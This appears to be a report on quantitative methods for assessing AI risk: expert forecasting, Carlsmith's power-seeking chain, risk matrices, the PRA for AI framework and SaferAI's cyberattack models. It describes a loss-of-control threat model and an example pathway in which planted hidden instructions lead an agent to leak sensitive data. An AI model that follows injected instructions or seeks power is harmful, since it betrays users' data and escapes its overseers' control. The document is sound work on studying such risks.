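Neither experts nor superforecasters are reliably more accurate. Experts came closer on AI progress in the 2022 tournament, and superforecasters came closer on the lab trial. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a 2023 contest on AI benchmarks in which both groups underestimated progress, experts by more. Over all 38 questions with known answers in the 2022 tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not clearly beat that rule.

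This supports using a large panel and comparing its median with a trend line if one exists. A harm that has never occurred has no trend line to compare against.

### Loss of control over advanced AI

No event has tested anyone's estimate of the chance that humans permanently lose control to AI. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the question into six steps. An existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential or permanently and drastically reduces it. The systems in question have advanced abilities, make plans, and understand their strategic situation. Each probability assumes that the steps above it have happened:

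| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than useful-looking ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
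| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith published the estimate of about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later.

#### Does the chain understate the risk?

Critics of such chains, including Yudkowsky, argue that multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes almost anything look unlikely. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

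Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each is conditional on the earlier steps, so the objection is to the estimates people give. People hesitate to give probabilities as high as 95%, for example. If six steps each have a true probability of 95%, the product is 74%, but someone who cautiously estimates 80% for each gets 26%. People also forget to update on the earlier steps. If companies have already deployed power-seeking systems that caused a trillion dollars of damage, safeguards have evidently failed, and the next failure is more likely than it seems from today. Finally, a chain covers only one route to the outcome, and a second route that was independent and equally likely would nearly double the total probability.

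Averaging reviewers' probabilities at each step can lower the final estimate further. Suppose one reviewer gives 90% to each of six steps and another gives 30%. Their final estimates are 53% and 0.07%, which average 27%. Averaging at each step first gives 60% for all six steps, which multiply to 4.7%. The analyst should multiply each reviewer's probabilities together before averaging across reviewers.

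#### Or does it overstate the risk?

The opposite objection is that a chain of probabilities treats every unstated premise as certain. If Carlsmith's argument needs two more steps that each have a 50% chance, his estimate falls from 5.1% to 1.3%. A detailed story can also seem more plausible than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less probable. People who have no idea how likely a step is tend to answer near 50%, and six such answers multiply to 1.6%, a large probability for something that has never happened.

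*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a more general form of this doubt. A sceptic may find no flaw in any step of an argument and still distrust its conclusion, because abstract arguments with many steps often fail in ways nobody foresaw. This helps explain why superforecasters and AI safety researchers still disagreed about the risk after discussing it, even though they agreed on many predictions about AI itself.

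Each objection can be right about some experts. An analyst can check by asking each expert for the overall probability as well as the probability of each step, then asking about any large difference between the overall figure and the product of the steps. If the overall figure is higher, the expert may have another route in mind or may have given estimates that were too low at each step. If it is lower, the chain is probably missing a premise the expert doubts.

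#### What later models add

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns Carlsmith's six-step chain into an interactive calculation. It includes estimates from AI safety researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report. Their median result is 9.15%. A few reviewers have no result because they were reluctant to accept the six steps as the right way to divide the question.

The model fits a distribution to the spread of the reviewers' estimates instead of keeping only the median. About 10% of that distribution lies above a 17% chance of catastrophe, and 5% lies above 27%. The model also includes arguments that don't rely on the chain, such as the comparison with humans displacing other species as the most powerful on Earth. Users rate these arguments and choose their weight. For example, if a chain result of 9.15% gets three times the weight of a 2% estimate from an outside argument, a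 simple weighted average would be 7.4%.

These additions show which assumptions cause a disagreement, but they add no evidence about whether AI will escape control, and the weights are also judgements. The fitted distribution describes the opinions of a small group of people who already worked on AI safety, so a broader set of reviewers could change it substantially.

The Forecasting Research Institute instead made the forecasts depend on the pace of progress. It asked LEAP members for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years:

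| Catastrophe by | Slow AI progress to 2030 | Rapid AI progress to 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

This covers more than loss of control, since AI could also kill that many people through misuse, and it leaves out a loss of control that kills few people. But the condition is useful because it should be fairly clear by 2030 which column applies, whereas nobody can observe most of Carlsmith's later steps until it is too late to act on them.

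Analysts lack good seed questions for using Cooke's method to decide whose estimates to trust. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that experts have no track record on human-level AI, which makes calibration difficult. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for a substitute in its 2022 tournament and found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risks. Anyone who combines the estimates of worried and unworried forecasters into one probability therefore has to choose the weights without evidence, and should show how the answer changes under other weights.

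## Severity scales and risk matrices

Each row of a risk table needs a severity as well as a frequency, and severity needs a unit. The hospital group has so far counted serious harms, which works if those harms are about equally severe. To compare injuries with the price of a safeguard, it has to measure them in money. Suppose each serious harm costs $100,000 in treatment and compensation. If the pharmacists check doses against the same outdated table as the AI system, the resulting 10.5 serious harms a year cost $1.05 million.

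### Putting harms into one unit

Economists usually put a money value on deaths based on what people pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

Many severity scales imply a price for a death without stating it, because they put a number of deaths and a sum of money at the same level. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) puts one death at the same level as $10 million. The Delphi study's threshold for catastrophe, a million deaths or $100 billion, implies only $100,000 a death. This difference can reverse the ranking of two risks. At $10 million a death, an epidemic that kills 10,000 people is twice as bad as a cyberattack that costs $50 billion and kills nobody, but at $100,000 a death, the cyberattack is 50 times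 as bad as the epidemic.

Lost privacy and damage to institutions are harder to price. On Wisakanto and colleagues' scale, a leak of a million medical records is as bad as one death if each record counts as a $10 loss, and as bad as 100 deaths if each counts as $1,000. The credibility of an election is even harder to price because nobody buys or sells it. SCSP, an American policy organisation, lists harms to health, to rights and to democratic structures under separate headings, with no common unit.

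Some scales use words instead. The *Appendix* on risk consequences from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency grades harms from government AI in five levels, from "insignificant" to "severe". For access to public services, a brief technical problem that doesn't prevent anyone's access is insignificant, while a limited and reversible loss of access is minor. Such descriptions are easier to apply than monetary values. But if a "major" loss of privacy and a "major" injury get the same priority, whoever wrote the table has still judged them equally bad. Reporting deaths, dollars and exposed records in separate columns is more transparent, although somebody will eventually have to weigh them against each other.

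### When a few events do most of the harm

The faulty software update that the hospital group fears would corrupt doses on every ward. Suppose this happens once in a century and lasts a week before anyone notices. If the pharmacists' reference data are corrupted too, about 20,000 wrong doses reach patients, and 10% of them cause serious harm:

| Pathway | Events per year | Cost per event | Expected cost per year |
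|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing errors | 10.5 | $100,000 | $1.05 million |
| Faulty update | 0.01 | $200 million | $2 million |

The expected total is $3.05 million a year, but the actual cost is about $1.05 million in 99 years out of 100 and about $201 million in the other. Past costs are also a poor guide to the expected total. A ten-year record has a 90% chance of containing no faulty update, and its average would then be about a third of the true figure. If the record did contain one, its average would be $21 million, about seven times the true figure.

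Harm is heavy-tailed when extreme events are common enough to make up much of the total. A standard model is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an incident costs more than *x* is:

P(cost > x) = (m ÷ x)^α

Here *m* is the smallest possible cost, and a lower α means a heavier tail. With a minimum of $100,000:

| α | Median cost | Average cost | Share of total cost from the costliest 1% of incidents |
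|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $126,000 | $150,000 | 5% |
| 1.5 | $159,000 | $300,000 | 22% |
| 1.2 | $178,000 | $600,000 | 46% |
| 1.1 | $188,000 | $1,100,000 | 66% |

The typical incident is similar in all four rows, but the average rises sevenfold. An analyst who has seen only a few dozen incidents can't reliably tell an α of 1.2 from one of 1.1, so they can't say which average is right. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. Real losses have an upper limit, but with α this low, the average depends mainly on where the analyst sets that limit. For harms like these, a risk curve is much more informative than the average.

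AI can make harm heavy-tailed because many people use the same model. Imagine 100 hospital groups, each with a 1 in 100 chance a year of a $200 million failure. If they use unrelated systems, about one group fails in an average year, and more than four almost never fail in the same year. An insurer could cover them all for a little over $2 million each. If they all use one model and the fault is in the model, there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that they all fail together, costing $20 billion. The expected cost is the same, but such a year would probably bankrupt the insurer. Each failure would also do more harm, because a hospital in trouble could not send its patients to a neighbour.

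Wisakanto and colleagues call this "correlation" and warn that tests of a single system may not reveal it. In one of their examples, a bias in AI diagnoses spreads across healthcare providers that use similar models. A patient misdiagnosed at one hospital may then get the same wrong diagnosis at the next.

### Ranks and risk matrices

Organisations without reliable numbers often use ranks instead. An ordinal scale, such as "rare, unlikely, possible, likely, almost certain", puts levels in order without specifying how far apart they are. A risk matrix is a grid with a likelihood scale on one side and a severity scale on the other. Each cell has a priority, usually marked by a colour from green to red, and sometimes a score found by multiplying the two ranks.

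On a typical five-by-five matrix, the hospital's dosing errors might be rated almost certain (5) but minor (2), for a score of 10. The faulty update would be rated rare (1) and severe (5), for a score of 5. The dosing errors therefore get twice the update's score, even though the update has almost twice the expected cost.

The problem is multiplying the ranks, because ranks carry only an order. An analyst could replace the severity ranks 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 with 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 without changing what they mean. The dosing errors would then score 15 and the update 81. A result that depends on an arbitrary choice of labels gives no information about the risks. Wolters Kluwer, a professional publisher, compares the practice to treating 70 degrees as twice as hot as 35. It cites guidance from the UK's aviation regulator in which the scores imply that a "remote" and "hazardous" event is twice as risky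 as an "improbable" and "major" one.

Failure mode and effects analysis has a version with three ranks, the risk priority number:

Risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Each rank usually runs from 1 to 10, and a high detection rank means that the failure is hard to notice. The outdated dosing table might get 7 × 6 × 6 = 252 and the faulty update 10 × 2 × 8 = 160, which again puts the update second. A rare disaster with ranks of 10, 2 and 5 gets the same score, 100, as a constant nuisance with ranks of 2, 10 and 5.

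Ranks can be combined sensibly if they have numerical definitions. If every step on both scales stands for a factor of ten, the ranks are logarithms, and the analyst should add them, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

### Cox's proof

The risk analyst Tony Cox showed that a matrix can misrank risks even without multiplied scores. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post, explains the proof. Probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and risk is their product. Combinations with equal risk lie on a downward-sloping curve, since probability = risk ÷ severity. The edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical, so they cannot follow this curve.

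Cox makes three modest demands of a matrix:

- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** a risk whose probability and severity both rise can't jump from green to red without passing through another colour.
- **Consistent colouring:** equal risks get the same colour, as far as a grid allows. Only the intermediate colours may break this rule.

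Weak consistency already rules out many designs. A red cell can't share an edge with a green one, because an equal-risk curve through that edge would have some green points above it and some red points below it. The bottom row and left column can't contain a red cell either, because every cell there includes risks close to zero, which are smaller than some of the risks in the green corner cell.

With all three demands, a three-by-three matrix in three colours can have only one design:

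| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Medium probability | Green | Yellow | Yellow |
| Low probability | Green | Green | Green |

Even this matrix ranks some risks in the wrong order. If each band covers a third of the scale, an event with a probability of 0.30 and the maximum severity of 1 is green, with a risk of 0.30, while an event with 0.34 on both scales is yellow, with a risk of 0.12. The matrix guarantees little more than that any red risk is larger than any green one. For AI, the green bottom row is the most worrying part, because nearly every catastrophe that people fear has a probability below one third and would therefore be rated green.

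Risk matrices do worst when severe events are rare and mild ones are common, which is the usual pattern. For example, a two-by-two matrix might rate a risk "medium" if either its probability or its severity is above 0.5, and "low" if neither is. It would rate a risk with probability 0.65 and severity 0.10 as medium, and one with probability 0.40 and severity 0.35 as low, even though probability times severity is 0.065 for the first and 0.14 for the second. If most of an organisation's risks follow this pattern, choosing between them at random would be better than using the matrix.

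Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, also observed that little research had tested whether matrices improve decisions. Matrices still remained popular. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, describes a review that found 30 papers promoting them as best practice. It lists range compression, in which very different risks share a cell, among their known flaws. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, counts 24 problems and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods.

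### The case for coarse bands

Krisper's advice helps only if somebody can supply the numbers. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that nobody can do this for unprecedented AI risks, and that an exact probability would be false precision. They prefer bands that each span a factor of ten or more. They also want assessors to cover many risks roughly instead of a few precisely, and consider "a mediocre answer to the right question" more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

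Bands with numerical limits avoid some of Cox's results. His proof about the bottom row relies on probabilities that go down to zero. If the lowest band stops at 1 in 100 million, a catastrophe that could kill billions can still get a high rating. Engineers can also define the levels concretely. A commenter on Eight to Late describes a crewed spaceflight programme that defines all five levels of each scale in engineering terms for every class of risk.

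But a band represents the uncertainty only if it is wide enough to cover it. The hospital group's three experts estimated that 1, 10 and 200 in 1,000 similar groups would suffer a faulty update in a year. Those estimates span three tenfold bands, so choosing one would conceal most of the disagreement. The group could report the range instead. At $200 million per failure, it implies an expected cost of $0.2 million to $40 million a year, or from a fifth of the cost of the dosing errors to almost 40 times that cost. Reporting this is just as honest about the poor data as using bands, and the group can use the range in further calculations. Bands are a reasonable way to collect rough judgements, but a matrix loses most of the information when it combines two bands into one score.

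### The PRA for AI framework

Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, a nonprofit project, adapted probabilistic risk assessment from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace to general-purpose AI. Their framework, PRA for AI, is a spreadsheet workbook in which assessors start with a list of system features and end with a report card.

#### Finding scenarios

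The assessors start from a taxonomy of 61 "aspects" of an AI system and its surroundings, which PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* lists in full:

| Category | Groups | Aspects | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Reasoning; agency; general knowledge; interaction with the environment; richness of engagement | 32 | Deductive reasoning, situational awareness, use of software tools |
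| Domain knowledge | High-risk fields | 5 | Life sciences, software engineering |
| Affordances (what the system's setting lets it do) | Operational affordances | 6 | Access control, speed and scale |
| Impact domains | Individuals; society; the biosphere | 18 | Privacy, institutions, biodiversity |

The taxonomy has two more levels below the aspects, one for clusters of hazards and one for single hazards, and assessors extend them to suit the system. The categories overlap on purpose, so the taxonomy works as a checklist but not for counting.

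For each aspect, assessors imagine it at its highest plausible level with everything else fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. More thorough assessments also examine pairs. Ten groups form 45 pairs, but 61 aspects form 1,830, which is probably why the recommended standard assessment works mainly with groups.

Assessors must look for harm from competence, such as planning a cyberattack, and from incompetence, such as giving a wrong dose. Gipiškis and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between capabilities and inadequacies. Competence and incompetence can combine, as when a system that plans well but foresees side effects poorly carries out an unsafe plan very effectively. Ordinary accuracy tests mostly detect incompetence, but Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms, so requiring assessors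 to consider both seems sensible.

The next step is to write a pathway with six elements. One of the paper's examples involves an AI agent that reads outside documents into its own knowledge base:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Source aspect | The agent manages its own data |
| Hazard next to the source | An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions |
| Intermediate step | The agent adds the document to its knowledge base |
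| Propagation operator (how the risk spreads or grows) | The agent retrieves the instructions during routine work |
| Hazard next to the harm | The agent sends sensitive data to an outsider |
| Terminal aspect | Individuals' privacy and security |

Assessors can build the chain forwards from the source, as in an event tree, or backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree. The framework has 26 propagation operators, including correlation, targeted misuse and the slow accumulation of small harms.

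#### Severity and likelihood bands

Severity has six levels. An event qualifies for a level by reaching any of several thresholds, including these:

| Level | Deaths | Damage | People out of work for a year or more | Reference example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | 300 | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2 Tragic | 20 | $200 million | 6,000 | A plane crash |
| 3 Severe | 700 | $7 billion | 200,000 | Hurricane Katrina |
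| 4 Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | 12 million | The Iraq War; Brexit |
| 5 Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | 15,000 | The Second World War |
| 6 Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | Most people can't earn a living | A third world war |

Two of the figures look like misprints. At $10 million a death, level 4 should start at $400 billion, and the level 5 figure of 15,000 unemployed should be about a billion. The death thresholds come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, 34, 55, 89, 144) and rounding, so each band is wider than the last. Other rows of the scale describe geopolitical, economic, environmental and social damage in words. The scale has no row for privacy, although the pathway above ends in a loss of it, so an assessor would have to put a price on the leaked data or rely on the workbook's examples of harm.

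Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens within a chosen period, such as one or five years. The top level, 8, runs from 1 in 10 to certainty, and each level below it covers chances ten times smaller, down to level 1. Level 0 is for chances below 1 in a trillion, so no level covers chances between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. Everyday examples help assessors choose a level, but the framework mistakenly lists four of a kind in poker as rarer than a straight flush.

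The workbook then looks up a risk level from 0 to 9:

| Likelihood, at least | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
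| 1 in 100 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

This risk matrix is better than the five-by-five grid because its levels roughly add logarithms. Suppose 5% of the hospital group's serious harms are fatal. The dosing errors then have about a 40% chance of killing at least one patient in a year, which puts them at level 4. The faulty update would kill about 100 people. Its 1 in 100 chance lies on the border between two bands, so it gets level 4 or 5. Over five years it clearly gets level 5, while the dosing errors stay at level 4.

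The table still misranks some risks, because a step in severity changes expected deaths much more than a step in likelihood does. A 1 in 5 chance of 1,000 deaths gets level 7, with 200 expected deaths, while a 1 in 2,000 chance of 10 million deaths gets level 6, with 5,000 expected deaths.

#### A scenario from the workbook

The workbook gives examples of harm at each severity level. In one example of harm from competence, a system combines knowledge from several fields and discovers an effective new scam, which criminals use a handful of times to steal about $20 million. That amount puts the harm at severity 1. In a severity 3 example of harm from incompetence, a system with a flawed understanding of cause and effect makes disastrous decisions in a financial market or a nuclear plant.

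The examples have no likelihoods, so assessors must supply them. For the scam, an assessor might put the chance that the system has the capability this year at 50%, the chance that someone then misuses it at 20%, and the chance that the thefts reach this size at 50%. The product is 5%, which gives risk level 4. If the true chance were a tenth of that, the level would be 3. Test results can inform the estimate for a single step. For example, if testers get past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, that is partial evidence of how likely a criminal is to get past it.

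#### The report card

In PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, the report card shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects and the highest overall. It can also sort the scenarios into six kinds of societal breakdown, such as failing infrastructure or collapsing governance. A separate matrix shows the number of scenarios in each cell, and a log records the reasoning behind every estimate.

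Using the maximum keeps lower scores from diluting a serious risk, but it also means that risks never add up. Ten independent scenarios that each have a 5% chance of a plane-crash-sized disaster get level 5 on the card, the same as one such scenario, although the chance of at least one disaster is 40%. When assessors still disagree after discussion, the framework uses the highest estimate to avoid underestimating risk. The levels are therefore cautious upper estimates, and nobody should convert them back into frequencies.

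### Whether assessors agree

Wisakanto and colleagues do not report testing whether separate assessors reach the same levels. They acknowledge that the estimates are subjective and may not be perfectly reproducible, and in a comparison of assessment methods they rate their own "low" for enforcing objectivity. PRA for AI's *Characteristics of Increasingly General-Purpose AI Risk* warns that subjective probabilities could lead to inconsistent assessments. The evidence in the framework's favour is feedback from expert reviewers, who liked its structure but suggested calibration exercises for assessors. PRA for AI describes the workbook as an alpha version and lists a detailed case study as an upcoming feature.

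The two experts who classified incidents for the MIT AI Incident Tracker agreed only weakly about severity, even though the harms had already happened. Assessors who use PRA for AI may also disagree, because they have to judge harms that may never happen, although they have more detailed definitions.

The framework asks team members to make independent estimates before they compare their reasoning. As in a Delphi study, agreement after discussion would be weak evidence of reliability. A better test would have several teams separately assess the same system from the same documents, then compare both the scenarios they find and the levels they assign. Comparing the scenarios matters because two teams could arrive at the same overall level by coincidence, for entirely different reasons.

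## A worked case: AI-assisted cyberattacks

The fullest published attempt to combine pathways, frequencies, expert judgement and severity in one AI risk model deals with cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), from the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, presents nine models. Each estimates the yearly damage from one kind of attack, first without AI and then with it. Every factor gets a number and a range instead of a band. The models measure only economic harm, although an attack on a power grid can also kill people.

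### Six steps and nine scenarios

The method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of attack scenarios.
2. Break each scenario into factors that somebody can estimate.
3. Estimate each factor for attackers without AI.
4. Choose risk indicators, in this case benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change as the scores rise.
6. Combine the experts' estimates into a range for the total damage.

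A scenario consists of an attacker, a target and a method of attack. In the companion paper on the method, Murray and colleagues count 560 possible combinations. The team dropped unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and favoured attacks that had been common in the past. Attackers range from level 1 (amateurs) to level 5 (the top units of the most capable states), on a scale from RAND:

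| Attacker | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur (level 1) | Small firms, regional banks | Phishing, then altered invoices |
| One to three criminals (2) | Small organisations with sensitive data | Data theft with bought passwords, then extortion |
| One to three criminals (2) | Small firms | Phishing to steal passwords and sell them |
| Crime syndicate (3) | Banks, retailers, telecoms companies | Flooding a service with traffic until it fails |
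| Crime syndicate (3) | Small firms | Ransomware |
| Crime syndicate (3) | Large firms | Ransomware |
| Leading state-level group (4) | Regional electricity company | Sabotage |
| Leading state-level group (4) | Large electricity company | Sabotage |
| Top state unit (5) | Defence contractor | Espionage |

Each model multiplies four factors:

Expected damage per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × P(success) × damage per success

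Most risk models have a single frequency, but this one has separate figures for the number of actors and the number of attempts each one makes. The researchers separated them because AI could bring in new criminals or let existing ones attack more often, and these two changes call for different responses.

The team split the probability that an attack succeeds into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' actions under 14 objectives. They included a stage only if failing at it would end the attack. They decided against a detailed attack tree for one typical company network because data at that level are scarce and the experts would have had to estimate too many probabilities. The finished model is a Bayesian network.

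### The baseline without AI

The most detailed example is ransomware against small firms. A group of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, copies its data and encrypts its files. It then demands money both to unlock the files and to keep the data private. The group rents its ransomware from a larger criminal operator, which makes it an "affiliate". To estimate how many such groups exist, the researchers started with all affiliates and narrowed them down:

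| Assumption | Groups left |
|---|---|
| Eight large operators have 50 to 150 affiliates each | 700 |
| About a third are groups of around ten people | 200 |
| 40% of those attack firms of this size | 80 |
| 40% of those both steal and encrypt data | 32 |
| 29% of those get in through a software vulnerability | about 10 |

The estimated number of groups ranged from 1 under less generous assumptions to 40 under more generous ones. The researchers settled on 200 attempts per group per year, with a range of 75 to 500. They estimated a limit of about 150 from a group's working hours, and a figure of 350 by working back from known successes.

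These are the most likely success rates for the six stages that the experts later reconsidered:

| Stage | What the attackers achieve | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Entry to the network | 60% |
| Execution | Running their own code | 50% |
| Privilege escalation | Administrator rights | 70% |
| Lateral movement | Access to other machines | 65% |
| Impact | Encrypted files | 80% |
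| Financial theft | A ransom payment | 30% |

The product is 3.3%. Ten groups making 200 attempts each would collect about 66 ransoms a year. At $100,000 each, the amount such a group hopes for, the ransoms would total $6.6 million, not counting the victims' recovery costs. This is a rough check, because it uses the most likely values and leaves out stages that rarely fail, but it shows how the factors combine.

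The data behind these numbers are weak. The researchers found sources that put the share of ransomware attacks involving stolen data anywhere from 30% to 96%. They used 40%, from the source that was easiest to apply. Using 90% would raise the estimated number of groups from 10 to about 21. The number of attempts is even harder to estimate, because victims and criminals rarely publish failures and sources define an attempt differently. One source reports 493 million attempts in a year, or about 160,000 for every person working as an affiliate, so it probably counts every automated scan or email.

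Some of the sources also date from 2024 and 2025, when attackers could already use AI, so the baseline may include part of the effect the model is supposed to isolate.

An error in the number of groups matters less for uplift than for the dollar total. If there are really 21 groups and AI doubles them to 42, the ratio is still two. Errors in the probabilities cancel less completely, because a stage's baseline success rate limits how much AI can improve it. AI can raise an 80% success rate by a factor of 1.25 at most, but a 30% rate by a factor of more than three.

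A cybersecurity expert reviewed each baseline. To test the review, Murray and colleagues secretly changed three of the 12 probabilities in one scenario, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. That is encouraging, but the test involved one person, who knew that some values might be false, and the changes were large. When the researchers raised the success rate for execution from 50% to 85%, the reviewer called the estimates "probably a little high" and suggested 60%. A reviewer can catch a large error this way, but probably can't tell 50% from 60%.

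### Benchmarks as risk indicators

The researchers next had to connect these factors to something developers already measure. They looked at more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two that models had not yet mastered and whose tasks could be ranked by difficulty. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions and records how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench consists of real software vulnerabilities that people found and reported for a reward. It has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers had a language model rank the tasks in four ways, combined the rankings, and asked an expert to check a sample.

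Experts then estimated how likely attackers are to get through a stage if a certain task is the hardest that their AI model can solve more than nine times out of ten. Repeating the question for increasingly hard tasks gives a mapping from benchmark performance to each factor, which anyone can reuse when a new model comes out.

The mapping assumes that a model which solves one task can also solve all the easier ones, but real models don't behave like this. The best BountyBench system at the time, OpenAI's Codex running the o3 model, solved five tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47 from easiest to hardest. To place Codex on the scale, the team added up these ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks add up to no more than that. Since 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105, the mapping treats Codex as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks.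 Codex had failed 12 of those and solved three harder ones.

The human experts considered only five BountyBench tasks, so the team used the hardest of the five that was no harder than the task ranked 14th. Murray and colleagues give the chosen task's rank as 13th in one place and 16th in another. If 16th is right, the team should have used the task ranked 3rd, and the experts' estimates for "state of the art" AI are based on a more capable system than they should be.

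#### What the scores can't show

Neither benchmark tests deception or negotiation. The researchers still had to use them for the phishing scenario and for the chance that a victim pays a ransom, assuming that a model good at one thing tends to be good at others. Some of the experts doubted this, because developers now train models specifically on coding and mathematics, which may not make them better negotiators.

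*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), an earlier pilot study by SaferAI, shows how much experts' estimates depend on whether they trust the benchmark. Seven experts estimated the success rate of a single stage, in which criminals create and deploy malware. The baseline was 25%. They estimated 30–35% with the AI models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest Cybench tasks. These figures exclude two of the seven experts, who had misunderstood the question.

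The experts worked in two groups with the same materials. For the fourth of the five tasks, discussion brought estimates closer together within each group but left the groups far apart. The three remaining members of one group gave final estimates of 55%, 60% and 60%, while the two in the other both gave 33%. The first group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model this capable would help them a great deal. The second thought that competition puzzles are too tidy to resemble real malware development, which involves many connected problems.

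#### When models master the benchmark

In the nine models, "state of the art" means late 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted and Codex with o3 had solved 12.5% of BountyBench. Scores were rising fast, as GPT-4o had solved 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 20% in early 2025. The published "state of the art" estimates therefore shouldn't be applied to the models of late 2026, which need new scores.

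The mapping stops working as a measure once the benchmark is saturated, meaning that models can solve nearly all of it. The hardest Cybench task in the mapping ranks 38th out of 42. Once a model can solve that task, the factors that depend on Cybench stay the same for every stronger model, even if it is much more dangerous. If the experts' estimates are right, the result is then a lower bound on the risk. High scores may also mean that the model's training data included the benchmark's tasks, in which case the result is no longer a lower bound.

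The remedy is to add harder or more realistic indicators. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* extends the method by calibrating a cyber model with public incident data and tests on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. It also applies the same structure to biological weapons but finds too little evidence to support a numerical lower limit.

### What nine experts disagreed about

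SaferAI asked human experts about the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small firms. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the discussion between the two rounds of estimates. With ten factors and five levels of AI capability, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round. The exercise cost about $10,000 and took eight weeks.

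The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of groups or the cost of an attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, whereas ten groups could become a thousand.

But the experts disagreed on some points. Some expected AI to bring in newcomers who would work with old, publicly available ransomware code. Others argued that technical skill is not the main barrier, because an affiliate needs money and a reputation. LockBit, once the largest ransomware operator, asked new affiliates for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also disagreed about the number of attempts. Some pointed out that AI can automate the slowest technical work, and others that more attacks would attract more police attention. These disagreements are about how criminals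 behave, so a better AI benchmark would not settle them.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, as they should if they took the others' views seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38, but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value for AI-assisted attackers that was only a third of it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. With only nine experts on the panel, a slip like this can noticeably change the result.

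### Simulated experts

Repeating the exercise for the other eight scenarios would have cost about $80,000 and required a lot of scarce expertise. SaferAI instead used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware analyst and a specialist in network defence. A human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

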